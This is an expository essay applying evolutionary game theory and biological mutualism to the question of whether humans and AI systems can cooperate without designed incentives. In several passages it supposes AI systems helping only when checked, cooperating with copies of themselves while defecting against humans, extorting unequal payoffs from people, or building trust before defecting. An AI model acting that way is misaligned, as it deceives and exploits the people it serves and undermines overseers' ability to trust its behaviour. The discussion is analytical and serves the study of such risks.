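# Can stable cooperation between humans and AI systems arise without designed incentives?

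## What would cooperation without designed incentives be?

People and AI systems already help each other in ordinary work. A coding model fixes the bugs a software team reports, and the team pays for the computers the model runs on and restarts it when it crashes. The model's developer rewarded it in training with a score that rose when it did what users asked, and can penalise a version that stops doing so by retraining or withdrawing it. Would the help continue if nobody rewarded the AI for giving it or penalised it for holding back? Biologists and economists have long asked a similar question about animals and people, who also often do best by taking help and giving none.

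*Cooperation* here means giving something up to benefit another party. *Defection* means not cooperating while the other party may be cooperating. A *designed incentive* is a reward or penalty that someone adds to make a party cooperate. A bonus for finishing a job on time is a designed incentive, but the better harvest that two farmers get from a ditch they both keep clear is not, because no one arranged it to make them cooperate.

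### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, builds it from two numbers: the cost that a cooperator pays and the benefit that the other party receives. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the payoffs are these:

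| | Human cooperates | Human defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | AI 2, human 2 | AI −1, human 3 |
| **AI defects** | AI 3, human −1 | AI 0, human 0 |

If the human and the AI both cooperate, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net of 2. If the human cooperates, the AI gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the human defects, the AI gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. In both cases the AI gains 1 by defecting, because it keeps what it would have given up. The same is true for the human, so both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

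Much of the work that people and AI systems do together is not a prisoner's dilemma. If a coding model is used because it fixes bugs, it gives up nothing on balance by fixing them. The dilemma arises when helping the human makes the AI less widely used. For example, a tutoring system that teaches a pupil to manage without it loses a user, and a model that reports its own mistakes may lose a contract to one that hides them.

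### Selection in a population

The table describes two parties who meet once. Evolutionary game theory is the study of which behaviours spread in a large population whose members meet at random, with payoffs measured by how much a behaviour multiplies. The "evolution" need not be biological, and the players need not understand the game. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each player compares results with someone picked at random and, if the other did better, copies the other's behaviour with a probability that grows with the gap.

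The rule that describes this process is called the *replicator dynamics*. A behaviour spreads when it is more successful than the population's average and declines when it is less successful. Its new share of the population equals its old share multiplied by its success and divided by the average success.

Suppose that every member leaves 10 successors before any payoffs, that payoffs add to this number, and that 90 per cent of the population cooperates. A cooperator earns 1.7 on average and leaves 11.7 successors. A defector earns 2.7 and leaves 12.7. The population average is 11.8 successors, so the cooperators' share falls from 90 per cent to 89.2 per cent in one generation. About 26 generations later, cooperators are down to half the population, and their share keeps falling. Selection in this game therefore lowers the average payoff, from 2 in a population of cooperators towards 0.

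In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price popularised the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a behaviour that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The common behaviour must either earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or tie on that comparison and earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0, but cooperation is not, since a lone defector among cooperators gets 3 and everyone else gets 2.

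Two qualifications matter for AI. The replicator dynamics can only spread behaviours already present, so a population without a single defector stays cooperative forever. A long record of cooperation may therefore show only that no defector has appeared yet. Defection's takeover also depends on players meeting at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and Robert May in which players on a grid interacted only with their neighbours. When a defector received 2.8 against a cooperator and mutual cooperation gave each player 1.1, defection took over. When the defector received 1.2 instead, cooperators and defectors coexisted, although defecting was still the better choice in any single encounter. Cooperators survived without any added reward for cooperating because enough of them had other cooperators as neighbours.

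### What stands in for reproduction

AI systems do not breed, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will still act on them, because companies will copy the designs that do well and drop the rest. He gives three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations retain traits of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He argues that AI development will meet all three.

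*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a version closer to present practice. A new model starts from a parent model and keeps most of its traits, with small changes from fine-tuning or a different mix of training data. People then use test results to decide which models to use more and build on next, so selection acts on what the tests can measure. In one simulation, only a tenth of the available traits came from a cluster that scored well and did harm, but traits that did both made up about 32 per cent of those in the final population. Because these are simulated traits with assigned values, we can learn little about real models from the size of the effect, but the selection process resembles the way real models are developed.

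Money and computing power help determine which AI systems have successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines an AI's fitness as the amount of computing resource that humans choose to give its descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. They estimate that a generation lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Their unit of competition is the *lineage*, a set of AI systems that share an inherited policy, such as a model family and its successors.

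In these accounts, people control most of the copying, or at least the computers it needs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory case of literal self-copying. A population of 100 small "organisms", all descended from one ancestor, competed for a fixed computing budget, and the experimenters selected only for how many offspring each produced and how many of those worked. After 16 generations, all 88 working organisms descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. Copying errors and a limited budget were enough to produce this result. Neither this case nor the commercial version, in which a company rents more servers for a model that sells, requires a wish to survive.

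### Three readings of "without designed incentives"

On the mildest reading, nobody adds a reward or penalty, but the situation still has its own payoffs. If the coding model's repairs keep the software team in business, and the team's business keeps the servers running, then the model's lineage gains from helping, though nobody set this up to encourage it. People may also go back to systems that served them well because it suits them. Such payoffs may or may not favour cooperation. In the one-shot table they do not, so something else about the situation, such as the prospect of meeting again, would have to change them.

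On a stricter reading, humans also have no deliberate policy of returning help. They do not track which systems have helped them or direct money or repairs to those systems. An AI lineage may still gain when humans prosper, but so does every rival lineage that contributed nothing. This makes it doubtful that shared prosperity is enough to sustain cooperation. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours giving humans no help when humans support helpful and unhelpful systems equally.

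On the strictest reading, cooperation without designed incentives depends only on the AI's disposition, its settled tendency to act in a certain way. The AI accepts a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3. A single system can do this indefinitely, much as an honest person returns a wallet when nobody is looking. Cooperation is less secure in a population of such systems, because each one gives up 1 in every encounter, so a variant without the disposition will spread unless something makes up the difference.

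When customers drop an unhelpful assistant, its lineage loses computing power just as it would under a penalty. But the customers mostly want a better assistant and aren't trying to discipline the old one, so by the definition above, ordinary customer choice belongs to the situation's own payoffs. A developer's rule that it will retrain any model that fails an honesty test, by contrast, is a designed incentive.

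Training complicates all three readings, because rewards have usually shaped an AI's disposition before anyone asks how it behaves without them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a first phase called pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict how human-written documents continue, followed by further training. According to one account, which *From personas to intentions* takes as a good first approximation, this later training selects and refines a fairly stable persona that the model already has from pre-training. If that is right, an assistant's willingness to help comes partly from imitating people who help each other in text, and partly from a developer who picked out that tendency and strengthened it with rewards.

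After training, a deployed copy with fixed parameters receives no score for its answers. Its help may therefore be unrewarded now, even though rewards in training produced its disposition to help. Such help counts as cooperation without designed incentives only if we ignore that training. The developer may also still be choosing which version to fund next, which deliberately rewards the lineage for its help even if no single copy gains anything.

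### Origin, maintenance and sufficiency

It is therefore worth asking separately where cooperation came from, what maintains it now, and whether there is enough of it. Lo and Zhao draw nearly the same distinction, between the emergence of human-beneficial behaviour, its persistence, and its sufficiency for human survival.

George Price's equation, which Harris uses, shows how easily an observer can mistake one cause of a trait's persistence for another. It divides the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two terms. The first, selection, is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is negative when those with the trait leave fewer successors. The second is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves. In biology, this second term comes from mutation. For AI systems, it would include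 whatever developers change in training.

In the population with 90 per cent cooperators, selection lowers the share of cooperators by about 0.8 percentage points per generation. Developers could offset this loss by retraining one in fourteen of the defectors' successors to cooperate in each generation. The share would then stay at 90 per cent, and an observer who saw only the share might conclude that cooperation was sustaining itself. The share would begin to fall in the first generation without retraining.

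Stable cooperation may not be sufficient to benefit humans. Suppose that humans always help and that AI systems help in return only part of the time. In each encounter, humans lose 1 by helping and gain 3 if the AI helps. On average, they do better than with no dealings at all only if the AI helps in more than one third of encounters. A population of AI systems that helped in 20 per cent of encounters could be stable and still leave humans worse off by an average of 0.4 per encounter.

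### The range of answers

The hopeful answer goes back to the English writer Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, sent to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler thought that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He expected machines to become the superior race, but thought it reasonable to suppose that they "will treat us kindly, for their existence is as dependent upon ours" as human existence is on the lower animals. People would still have to feed the machines, repair them and build new ones. But this dependence would be complete only until machines could reproduce themselves, and Butler noted that people had an interest in making that possible. He ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine, which suggests that the kindness he expected did not reassure him much. In his satirical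 novel *Erewhon* (1872), he attributed the argument that machines would be kind to people willing to "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future".

Later writers have mostly been less hopeful. Lo and Zhao make Butler's conjecture conditional, arguing that dependence can favour AI systems that benefit humans, but only if humans direct their support towards those systems. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with no motivation to cooperate with humans, even if some developers build altruistic ones, and he stresses that selfish behaviour can appear without anyone designing it. Codreanu (2026) is the least hopeful, arguing in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that stable human-AI cooperation is impossible without institutions that share out the risk left over when an AI's contribution turns out to be wrong. This does not quite contradict Butler, who was asking what would keep powerful machines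 from mistreating people, whereas Codreanu is asking who bears the loss when people rely on a machine that has nothing to lose.

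## When does repeated interaction keep self-interested parties cooperating?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each party gains 1 by defecting. If the two expect to meet again, a party that defects now may also lose some of the other's help later, and this loss can be larger than the gain. The size of the loss depends on the *continuation probability*, the chance that they will meet again after the current round.

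Take the coding model and the software team again, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Suppose the team helps the model in every round until the model first defects, and never helps it after that. If both cooperate throughout, the model earns 2 in the first round. The second round takes place with probability *w*, the third with probability *w*², and so on, so the model's expected total is

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*).

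If the model defects in the first round, it gets 3. After that it gets nothing, because the team has stopped helping and any help the model gave would only cost it 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 3, which means that *w* must be at least one third. With *b* for the benefit and *c* for the cost, the same steps give (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, or

*w* ≥ *c* / *b*.

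Waiting to defect until later does not help the model, since the expected future looks the same from every round.

A continuation probability of one third is a low threshold, since the parties then meet only 1.5 times on average. The threshold rises as the benefit shrinks. If help were worth 1.1 instead of 3, the continuation probability would have to be at least 0.91, or 11 meetings on average. Each party also has its own threshold. If the team's help is worth 1.25 to the model and the model still gives up 1, the model's threshold is 0.8, even if the team's is one third.

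If customers leave after a defection, selection will favour models that act as if they had done this calculation, even if no model plans ahead.

Selection can do this only if enough of the population reciprocates. Suppose some members always defect, while the others, the reciprocators, cooperate until their partner defects. If *w* is 0.9, a reciprocator earns 20 from another reciprocator and −1 from a defector. A defector earns 3 from a reciprocator and 0 from another defector. Reciprocators then do better on average if they make up more than one eighteenth of the population. If *w* is 0.5, they must make up more than half. A lone reciprocator always does worse than the defectors around it, so repetition can maintain cooperation more easily than it can start it. With AI systems, developers could create the initial group of reciprocators through training.

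### Known endings and unequal bargains

Suppose the team and the model know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither can lose later help by defecting, so both defect. Their choices in the ninth round can't change this, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning holds only if both parties know which round is the last and expect each other to reason the same way. A model with a published shutdown date is closer to this case than a model that could be replaced at any time, because the possibility of replacement only lowers the continuation probability.

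Even without a known ending, cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes. According to the *folk theorem*, if the continuation probability is high enough, the threat to stop helping can sustain any achievable division of payoffs that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself. In this game, either party can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting.

For example, the team might help in every round and the model only in every other round. The team would then average 0.5 per round and the model 2.5. If each side permanently stops helping once the other deviates from this pattern, neither gains by deviating as long as the continuation probability is at least about 0.77. Permanent defection by both sides is also stable. Under the folk theorem, repetition therefore permits mutual cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee humans much more than they would have had without dealing with AI.

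### Axelrod's tournaments and the problem of mistakes

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, to find out which strategies do well in practice. The winner among 14 entries was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, in which matches ended at random, and tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored its opponent in a match, but it earned the most points overall because it drew so many opponents into mutual cooperation and limited its losses to the rest.

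A strategy's success depends partly on which strategies it faces. Knight, Harper and colleagues calculated how likely each of 164 strategies was to take over a population of each of the others (*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 2018). Strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player matches. Some of the strategies that best resisted takeover had evolved "handshakes", opening moves they used to recognise copies of themselves. A population of AI systems could cooperate with each other in this way without cooperating with anyone else.

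Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose that a human and an AI both play it, and the AI defects once by accident. In the next round, the human defects in response, while the AI cooperates because the human had just cooperated. They then swap roles every round until another mistake breaks the pattern, and meanwhile each averages 1 instead of 2. If either party sometimes errs, however rarely, they will average 1 over a long enough game, because further mistakes lead them into mutual defection as often as back to mutual cooperation. This is a problem with AI because a user often can't tell a bug from a refusal to make an effort.

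*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives some defections. If each player forgives a third of them, a feud lasts three rounds on average. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, and we can work out the limit. Let *f* be the chance that a player forgives. Defecting against such a player saves *c* now and lowers the chance of help in the next round from 1 to *f*. Cooperation pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

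*w*(1 − *f*) ≥ *c* / *b*.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a near-certain next round, a player can forgive up to two thirds of defections. If the next round has only a 50% chance of happening, the limit is one third.

Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, a player repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and changes it if it earned 0 or −1. If the AI defects by accident, it earns 3 and defects again, while the human earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch, so cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. Because the punishment lasts only one round, the continuation probability must be at least one half instead of one third. The strategy does poorly against a permanent defector because it tries to cooperate every second round.

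Win-stay, lose-shift also makes it harder for unconditional cooperators to spread, because a player who defects against one by accident earns 3 and keeps defecting. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, an unconditional cooperator does as well as the rest. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift is still not safe from every possible sequence of newcomers. The title of *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* refers to this general difficulty.

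Recent simulations favour strategies with slightly longer memories. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a strategy that a program learned by trial and error. The strategy overlooks an opponent's defection in the first round, offers cooperation again after two rounds of mutual defection, and otherwise mostly copies the opponent. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, strategies that remembered two rounds slowly displaced those that remembered one, because they handled noise better, and made up 61 per cent of the population at equilibrium.

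Cooperation can still fail when players interact repeatedly. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) studied evolving populations in which players inherited their probabilities of responding in particular ways to earlier moves. The populations ended in either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, the rate at which new players replaced old ones, and how much the players remembered.

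### When one party sets the terms

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a long repeated game can fix the relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this *zero-determinant* strategies, some of which are extortionate.

Suppose that an AI cooperates with probability 5/7 after a round in which the human cooperated, and never after a round in which the human defected. If the human cooperates in a share *y* of rounds, the AI cooperates in 5*y*/7 of them. Over a long game,

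- the human averages 3 × 5*y*/7 − *y* = 8*y*/7;
- the AI averages 3*y* − 5*y*/7 = 16*y*/7.

The AI always gets twice as much as the human. The human does best by cooperating every time, which earns the human about 1.14 per round and the AI 2.29. Fair cooperation would have given each of them 2. The AI could even return only 40 per cent of the human's help. The human would then average 0.2 and the AI 2.6, and the human would still do worse by walking away. A human could do the same to an AI.

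Extortion works only if the other party gives in. If the human refuses, both get 0, and the AI gives up more than the human does. Two extortionists who meet soon stop cooperating, because each sometimes defects after cooperation and neither cooperates after a defection. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reported research showing that the selfish strategy fails over time in an evolving population. This is less reassuring when there are two populations, because AI systems that extort from humans and deal mostly with humans would seldom be hurt by meeting each other.

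Nowak, Christian Hilbe and Krishnendu Chatterjee later compared *partner* strategies, in which a player holds out for mutual cooperation, with *rival* strategies, in which a player tries never to earn less than the other. The two types make up a very small part of all direct reciprocity strategies, but Nowak told Harvard (2018) that "evolution always leads to one or the other".

A party can use the same kind of control to secure equal payoffs. In a long game, a player who uses tit-for-tat gets the same average payoff as the other player, whatever the other does, so the other can raise its own payoff only by raising both. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues asked in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025) whether an agent could learn to do this by itself, including in games whose payoffs change from round to round. Their agent, which they call an enforcer, starts with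 a random strategy and adjusts it after each round towards one that guarantees equal payoffs.

In one test, the enforcer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against 100 partners in turn, each with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy, in games that lasted 100 rounds on average. At the start, a partner could easily exploit the enforcer. By the end, the enforcer had in effect learned to play tit-for-tat. The payoffs that any partner could bring about lay close to a line running from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so whatever a partner did to raise its own payoff raised the enforcer's by about as much.

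McAvoy and colleagues also tried a game with two levels of help. Mild help lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3, while full help lowered the helper's by 2.5 and raised the partner's by 4. Two mild helpers therefore earned 2 each, and two full helpers earned 1.5 each. One player, the enforcer, used a strategy that made mild help the best choice for a self-interested partner, even when the enforcer was aiming for a relation between their payoffs that no strategy could guarantee. One party can therefore align a self-interested partner's incentives without an agreement between them or an authority over them.

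Some evidence suggests that people respond to reciprocation from machines. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes an experiment with 2,118 participants. Their odds of cooperating were about four times as high with a partner programmed to play tit-for-tat as with one that chose at random, after controlling for whether they believed the partner was a bot or a person.

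The enforcer result has two limits for human-AI cooperation. First, the partner must learn from its own payoffs over many rounds. A deployed model with fixed parameters does not do this, though its developer may. Second, McAvoy and colleagues study only games in which the two agents are interchangeable, but humans and AI systems have different needs and abilities. Also, a human who uses such a strategy to make an AI cooperate has added a designed incentive, even if the only penalty is withholding help.

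### Nowak's five rules

Nowak identified five mechanisms by which selection can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, each under a simple condition. One is repeated meetings between the same two parties.

| Mechanism | Condition | With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | The chance of meeting again exceeds one third |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | The chance of knowing the other's reputation exceeds one third |
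| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness exceeds one third |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | Each player has fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | The maximum group size *n* is less than twice the number of groups *m* |

These conditions describe a single population whose members all face the same costs and benefits, so they are only a rough guide to dealings between humans and AI.

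Direct reciprocity could hold between people and AI systems. A person may use the same assistant hundreds of times, which puts *w*, the probability of another interaction, far above one third. The assistant doesn't need to remember the person, as long as the person's decision to return affects which models survive. But one user provides only a tiny part of a model lineage's income, so the mechanism is stronger for a large customer than for an individual.

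*Indirect reciprocity* means helping those who have helped others. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) showed that it can evolve even if the same two individuals never meet twice. Indirect reciprocity suits AI well in one respect, because copies of a model share their parameters, so a report on how one copy behaved is informative about millions of others. But *q* has to be the chance of knowing how the system really behaves, and a system that helps only when someone is checking can still have an excellent reputation.

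*Hamilton's rule*, named after the biologist William Hamilton, gives the condition for kin selection. Suppose a gene makes its carrier help a relative, so that the carrier loses *c* and the relative gains *b*. If the relative carries a copy of the same gene by descent with probability *r*, the gene spreads when *rb* is greater than *c*. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, the condition is met for full siblings, where *r* is one half, but not for first cousins, where *r* is one eighth. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on the genes they share with their queen by helping her reproduce.

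Humans and AI systems have no common descent in this sense, so *r* between them is zero. Training on human writing may make an AI resemble people, but helping a person does not copy the AI's parameters. But two copies of the same model have an *r* of 1. Under Hamilton's rule, AI systems therefore have a reason to help one another but not to help us.

Network reciprocity, which let cooperators survive on Nowak and May's simulated grid, requires players to have few neighbours. A popular AI model deals with millions of people, too many to meet this condition, though an agent working with two colleagues would meet it. The theory also assumes that players copy neighbours who are doing better. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, point out that people in experiments did not do this, even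 though the theory's rule for when cooperation survives seemed to predict when they cooperated. Copying between people and AIs seems even less plausible, because their options are so different.

In group selection, groups with more cooperators outgrow other groups and split, and the new groups replace the old. Companies in which people and AI systems help each other might outcompete companies in which they don't. This would favour a helpful lineage of AI systems only if the lineage grew with its own company. An in-house model might do so, but a model sold to every company in an industry gains little from the success of any one of them.

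### Recognising the other party

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, May 2026) proposes a way for cooperation to evolve without assuming relatedness, population structure or an explicit rule of reciprocity. The idea began with an observation that Morozov described to Nautilus in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). His colleague had evolved small populations of neural networks that always became cooperative, and had no idea why.

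Older models often gave each individual a single probability of cooperating with anyone it met. Morozov and Feigel let this probability depend on the opponent. In the version that Morozov described to Nautilus, mutual cooperation earns each player 10, a lone cooperator loses 10, a lone defector gains 20 and mutual defection earns nothing. If each individual has one probability for all opponents, everyone in the simulated population is defecting after about 500 generations. The researchers found that high levels of cooperation can evolve when the probability depends on the opponent, in mathematical models, simulations and populations of neural networks.

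Recognition can help sustain cooperation. Suppose members of one group cooperate with each other, earning 10 from each other, and defect against everyone else. Unconditional defectors earn nothing because the group refuses to help them, so the group spreads. However, a newcomer that members mistake for one of their own earns 20 from each of them by defecting. Cooperation then depends on whether members can tell the newcomer from a real member.

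*Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) describes two simulated populations from the study, followed for 2,000 generations. One became almost entirely cooperative and stayed that way, while the other collapsed into defection. Morozov told Nautilus that a dominant group can collapse if its members don't cooperate with each other. Even a harmonious group eventually gives way to a mutant, after a chaotic transition.

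The Rutgers University press release, which Neuroscience News published as *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*, claims that cooperation can emerge "without special rules or genetic ties". This is fair in that nobody programmed the agents to return favours or help relatives, but misleading if it suggests that no special conditions are needed. The paper's abstract states that the mechanism requires consistent recognition of opponents over multiple encounters, which is demanding both for microbes and for people dealing with AI. *Evolving cooperation* describes an earlier model built to study the role of recognition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the idea is not new.

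Two limits of the model matter especially for AI. First, Morozov said that he and Feigel had left deception, such as hiding the features by which others recognise you, to future research. An AI system that can pass for a more helpful one could deceive others in this way. Second, the mechanism can favour cooperation within a group without favouring it between groups, so it is consistent with AI systems recognising and helping one another while defecting against humans.

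A party can also recognise a partner without understanding why it acted as it did. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that infers its partners' motives from their behaviour. The agent counts its own payoff in full and multiplies the other player's payoff by its degree of belief that the other player values payoffs in the same way. This belief starts at 0.5, so giving 3 at a cost of 1 is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 to the agent, and it gives. It stops giving when its belief falls below one third, which is again the ratio of cost to benefit.

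The Bayesian Reciprocator can interpret the same act differently depending on what came before. If Alice withholds help after Bob has helped her, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she withholds it after Bob has refused to help her, she may be reciprocating. Tit-for-tat can't make this distinction, which is why one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. In evolutionary simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies, and sustained cooperation across more games and at higher error rates.

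The selfish players in these simulations were easy to detect because they maximised their payoff in the present game and never gave up any of it to appear cooperative. The Bayesian Reciprocator identified them within a few encounters. An AI system that helped people in order to win their trust, and planned to stop once it had that trust, would look like a reciprocator until it defected.

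## How do different species stay in partnerships that benefit both?

Most land plants trade with fungi that live in their roots. The plant supplies carbon, and the fungus supplies phosphorus or other minerals from the soil. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) say in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* that this trade is more than 400 million years old. A plant can't infer its partner's motives the way the Bayesian Reciprocator does, and neither the plant nor the fungus has a designed incentive to cooperate.

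A *mutualism* is a relationship between two species from which both gain. Two of the usual explanations for cooperation hardly apply to mutualisms. Hamilton's rule explains help between relatives, but partners such as a plant and a fungus are not related. Tit-for-tat requires partners to recognise each other and remember what happened last time. According to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, these requirements rule out tit-for-tat in most close partnerships between species.

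### Why mutual benefit is not enough

Soybeans, peas and other legumes get nitrogen from bacteria called *rhizobia*, which live in small root swellings called *nodules*. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy the bacteria could have used to multiply, and one plant usually hosts several strains.

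Suppose ten strains live on one plant in equal numbers. A strain that fixes nitrogen gives up 1 unit of value. The plant then grows better and returns food worth 3 units, which it divides equally among all ten strains.

| Strains that fix nitrogen | Payoff to each strain that does | Payoff to each strain that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | – |

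If all ten strains fix nitrogen, they and the plant all do well. But in any mixture, a strain that fixes none ends up 1 unit better off than a strain that does, so it multiplies faster. A strain that fixes nitrogen bears the whole burden of doing so, while nine tenths of the benefit goes to its competitors.

With two strains instead of ten, a strain that fixes nitrogen gets back 1.5 for the 1 it gave up. It is now better off for helping, but its rival also gains 1.5 and gives up nothing. The helper still does worse than the rival on its own plant, although it may do better than bacteria on other plants.

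Biologists call defection in a mutualism *cheating*. Because cheats benefit without helping, they should take over and the partnership should collapse, yet many mutualisms are very old. Grasso and colleagues call this the mutualism paradox. A mutualism can last if helping doesn't reduce the helper's fitness, or if enough of the benefit returns to the individuals that helped.

### By-product benefits

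A species sometimes helps another as a side effect of helping itself. Predators learn to avoid poisonous butterflies by tasting some. Suppose they have to kill 100 butterflies to learn one wing pattern. Two poisonous species with different patterns then lose 100 each, but if they share a pattern, they lose 100 between them. Biologists call the evolution of a shared pattern in this way Müllerian mimicry.

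A butterfly with the shared pattern protects both itself and the other species. One with an unusual pattern is more likely to be eaten, so it gains nothing by defecting. Strictly speaking, this is mutualism without cooperation, because neither species gives anything up. The two may still conflict over which pattern to share. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that each species' original pattern may suit its own habitat, so each would do better if the other changed.

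Waste can work in the same way. *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival* refers to earlier models in which the conflict between two species disappears when one lives on the other's waste. But by-product help depends entirely on what suits the giver, and it stops if the giver finds a use for its waste.

### Partner-fidelity feedback

If two partners stay together long enough, a partner that helps the other can benefit in return. Biologists call this *partner-fidelity feedback*. Aphids, for example, carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from the aphids' diet of plant sap. The bacteria pass from mother to offspring, so bacteria that weaken their aphid reduce their own chances of having descendants.

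Grasso and colleagues tested how much this feedback can do by itself. In their model, one plant and one fungus trade for ten steps. Both need carbon and phosphorus, and each grows only as much as its scarcer resource allows. The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus.

Suppose a plant and a fungus both start at size 1. The plant gathers 1 unit of carbon but only 0.2 of phosphorus, while the fungus gathers 1 unit of phosphorus and no carbon. Without trade, the plant grows by 0.2 and the fungus doesn't grow. If each gives the other 40 per cent of what it gathers best, the plant grows by 0.6 and the fungus by 0.4.

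If the fungus keeps all its phosphorus, it still grows by 0.4, because it can't use the extra phosphorus without matching carbon. But the plant grows by only 0.2 and has less carbon to give in the next step. After two steps, a fungus that traded has reached a size of 2.04, while one that kept everything has reached only 1.88, so cheating reduces the fungus's own growth.

The researchers let trading strategies evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of gathering abilities. Stable mutualism evolved in 66 per cent of the combinations, although neither party could choose or penalise its partner. In other cases, one species became a parasite or a population died out. The 66 per cent depends on which combinations the researchers tested, so it is little guide to how common stable mutualism is in nature. The simulations do show that mutual benefit can be enough when each helper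 has its partner to itself. Real plants and fungi often have several partners at once, which raises the problem of the ten strains again.

### Partner choice

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called its clients. *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish* reports that a cleaner makes an average of 2,297 inspections and eats an average of 1,218 parasites per day. But cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, so to cooperate they have to eat the food they like less. A client usually jolts when a cleaner bites off mucus, so researchers can count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat.

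According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026), clients that can reach several cleaners typically swim off when one bites their mucus, and may go to a different cleaner next time. Clients with access to only one cleaner typically chase it instead. *Partner choice*, in which a party goes to whichever partner treats it best, works only for clients that can reach more than one cleaner.

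A client can also protect itself by ending a visit early. In Pessina and colleagues' model, a cleaner and a client meet only once. The client's benefit from being cleaned falls steadily as its parasites disappear, and the client leaves when the harm from mucus bites exceeds this benefit. A client whose benefit starts at 0.5 per unit of time will tolerate harm of almost 0.5 at first, but after 0.3 units of time its limit is 0.2. The cleaner doesn't know how many parasites the client had to begin with, so each bite risks ending the meal, and this risk grows during the visit.

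The model therefore predicts that cleaners will cheat less as a visit goes on, even though they are running out of parasites to eat. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, cooperate less as the end approaches.

To test this, the researchers filmed cleaners on a reef in French Polynesia and compared the time before a client's first jolt with the time between its first and second. In the laboratory, they fed cleaners from plates that held fish flakes and prawn. The cleaners preferred prawn, but the experimenter could take the plate away if they ate it. In both settings, cleaners cheated less as the interaction went on. The reef evidence covers only clients that stayed after a first bite, and those clients may have been unusually tolerant. The laboratory evidence avoids this problem because the experimenters decided when to remove the plates.

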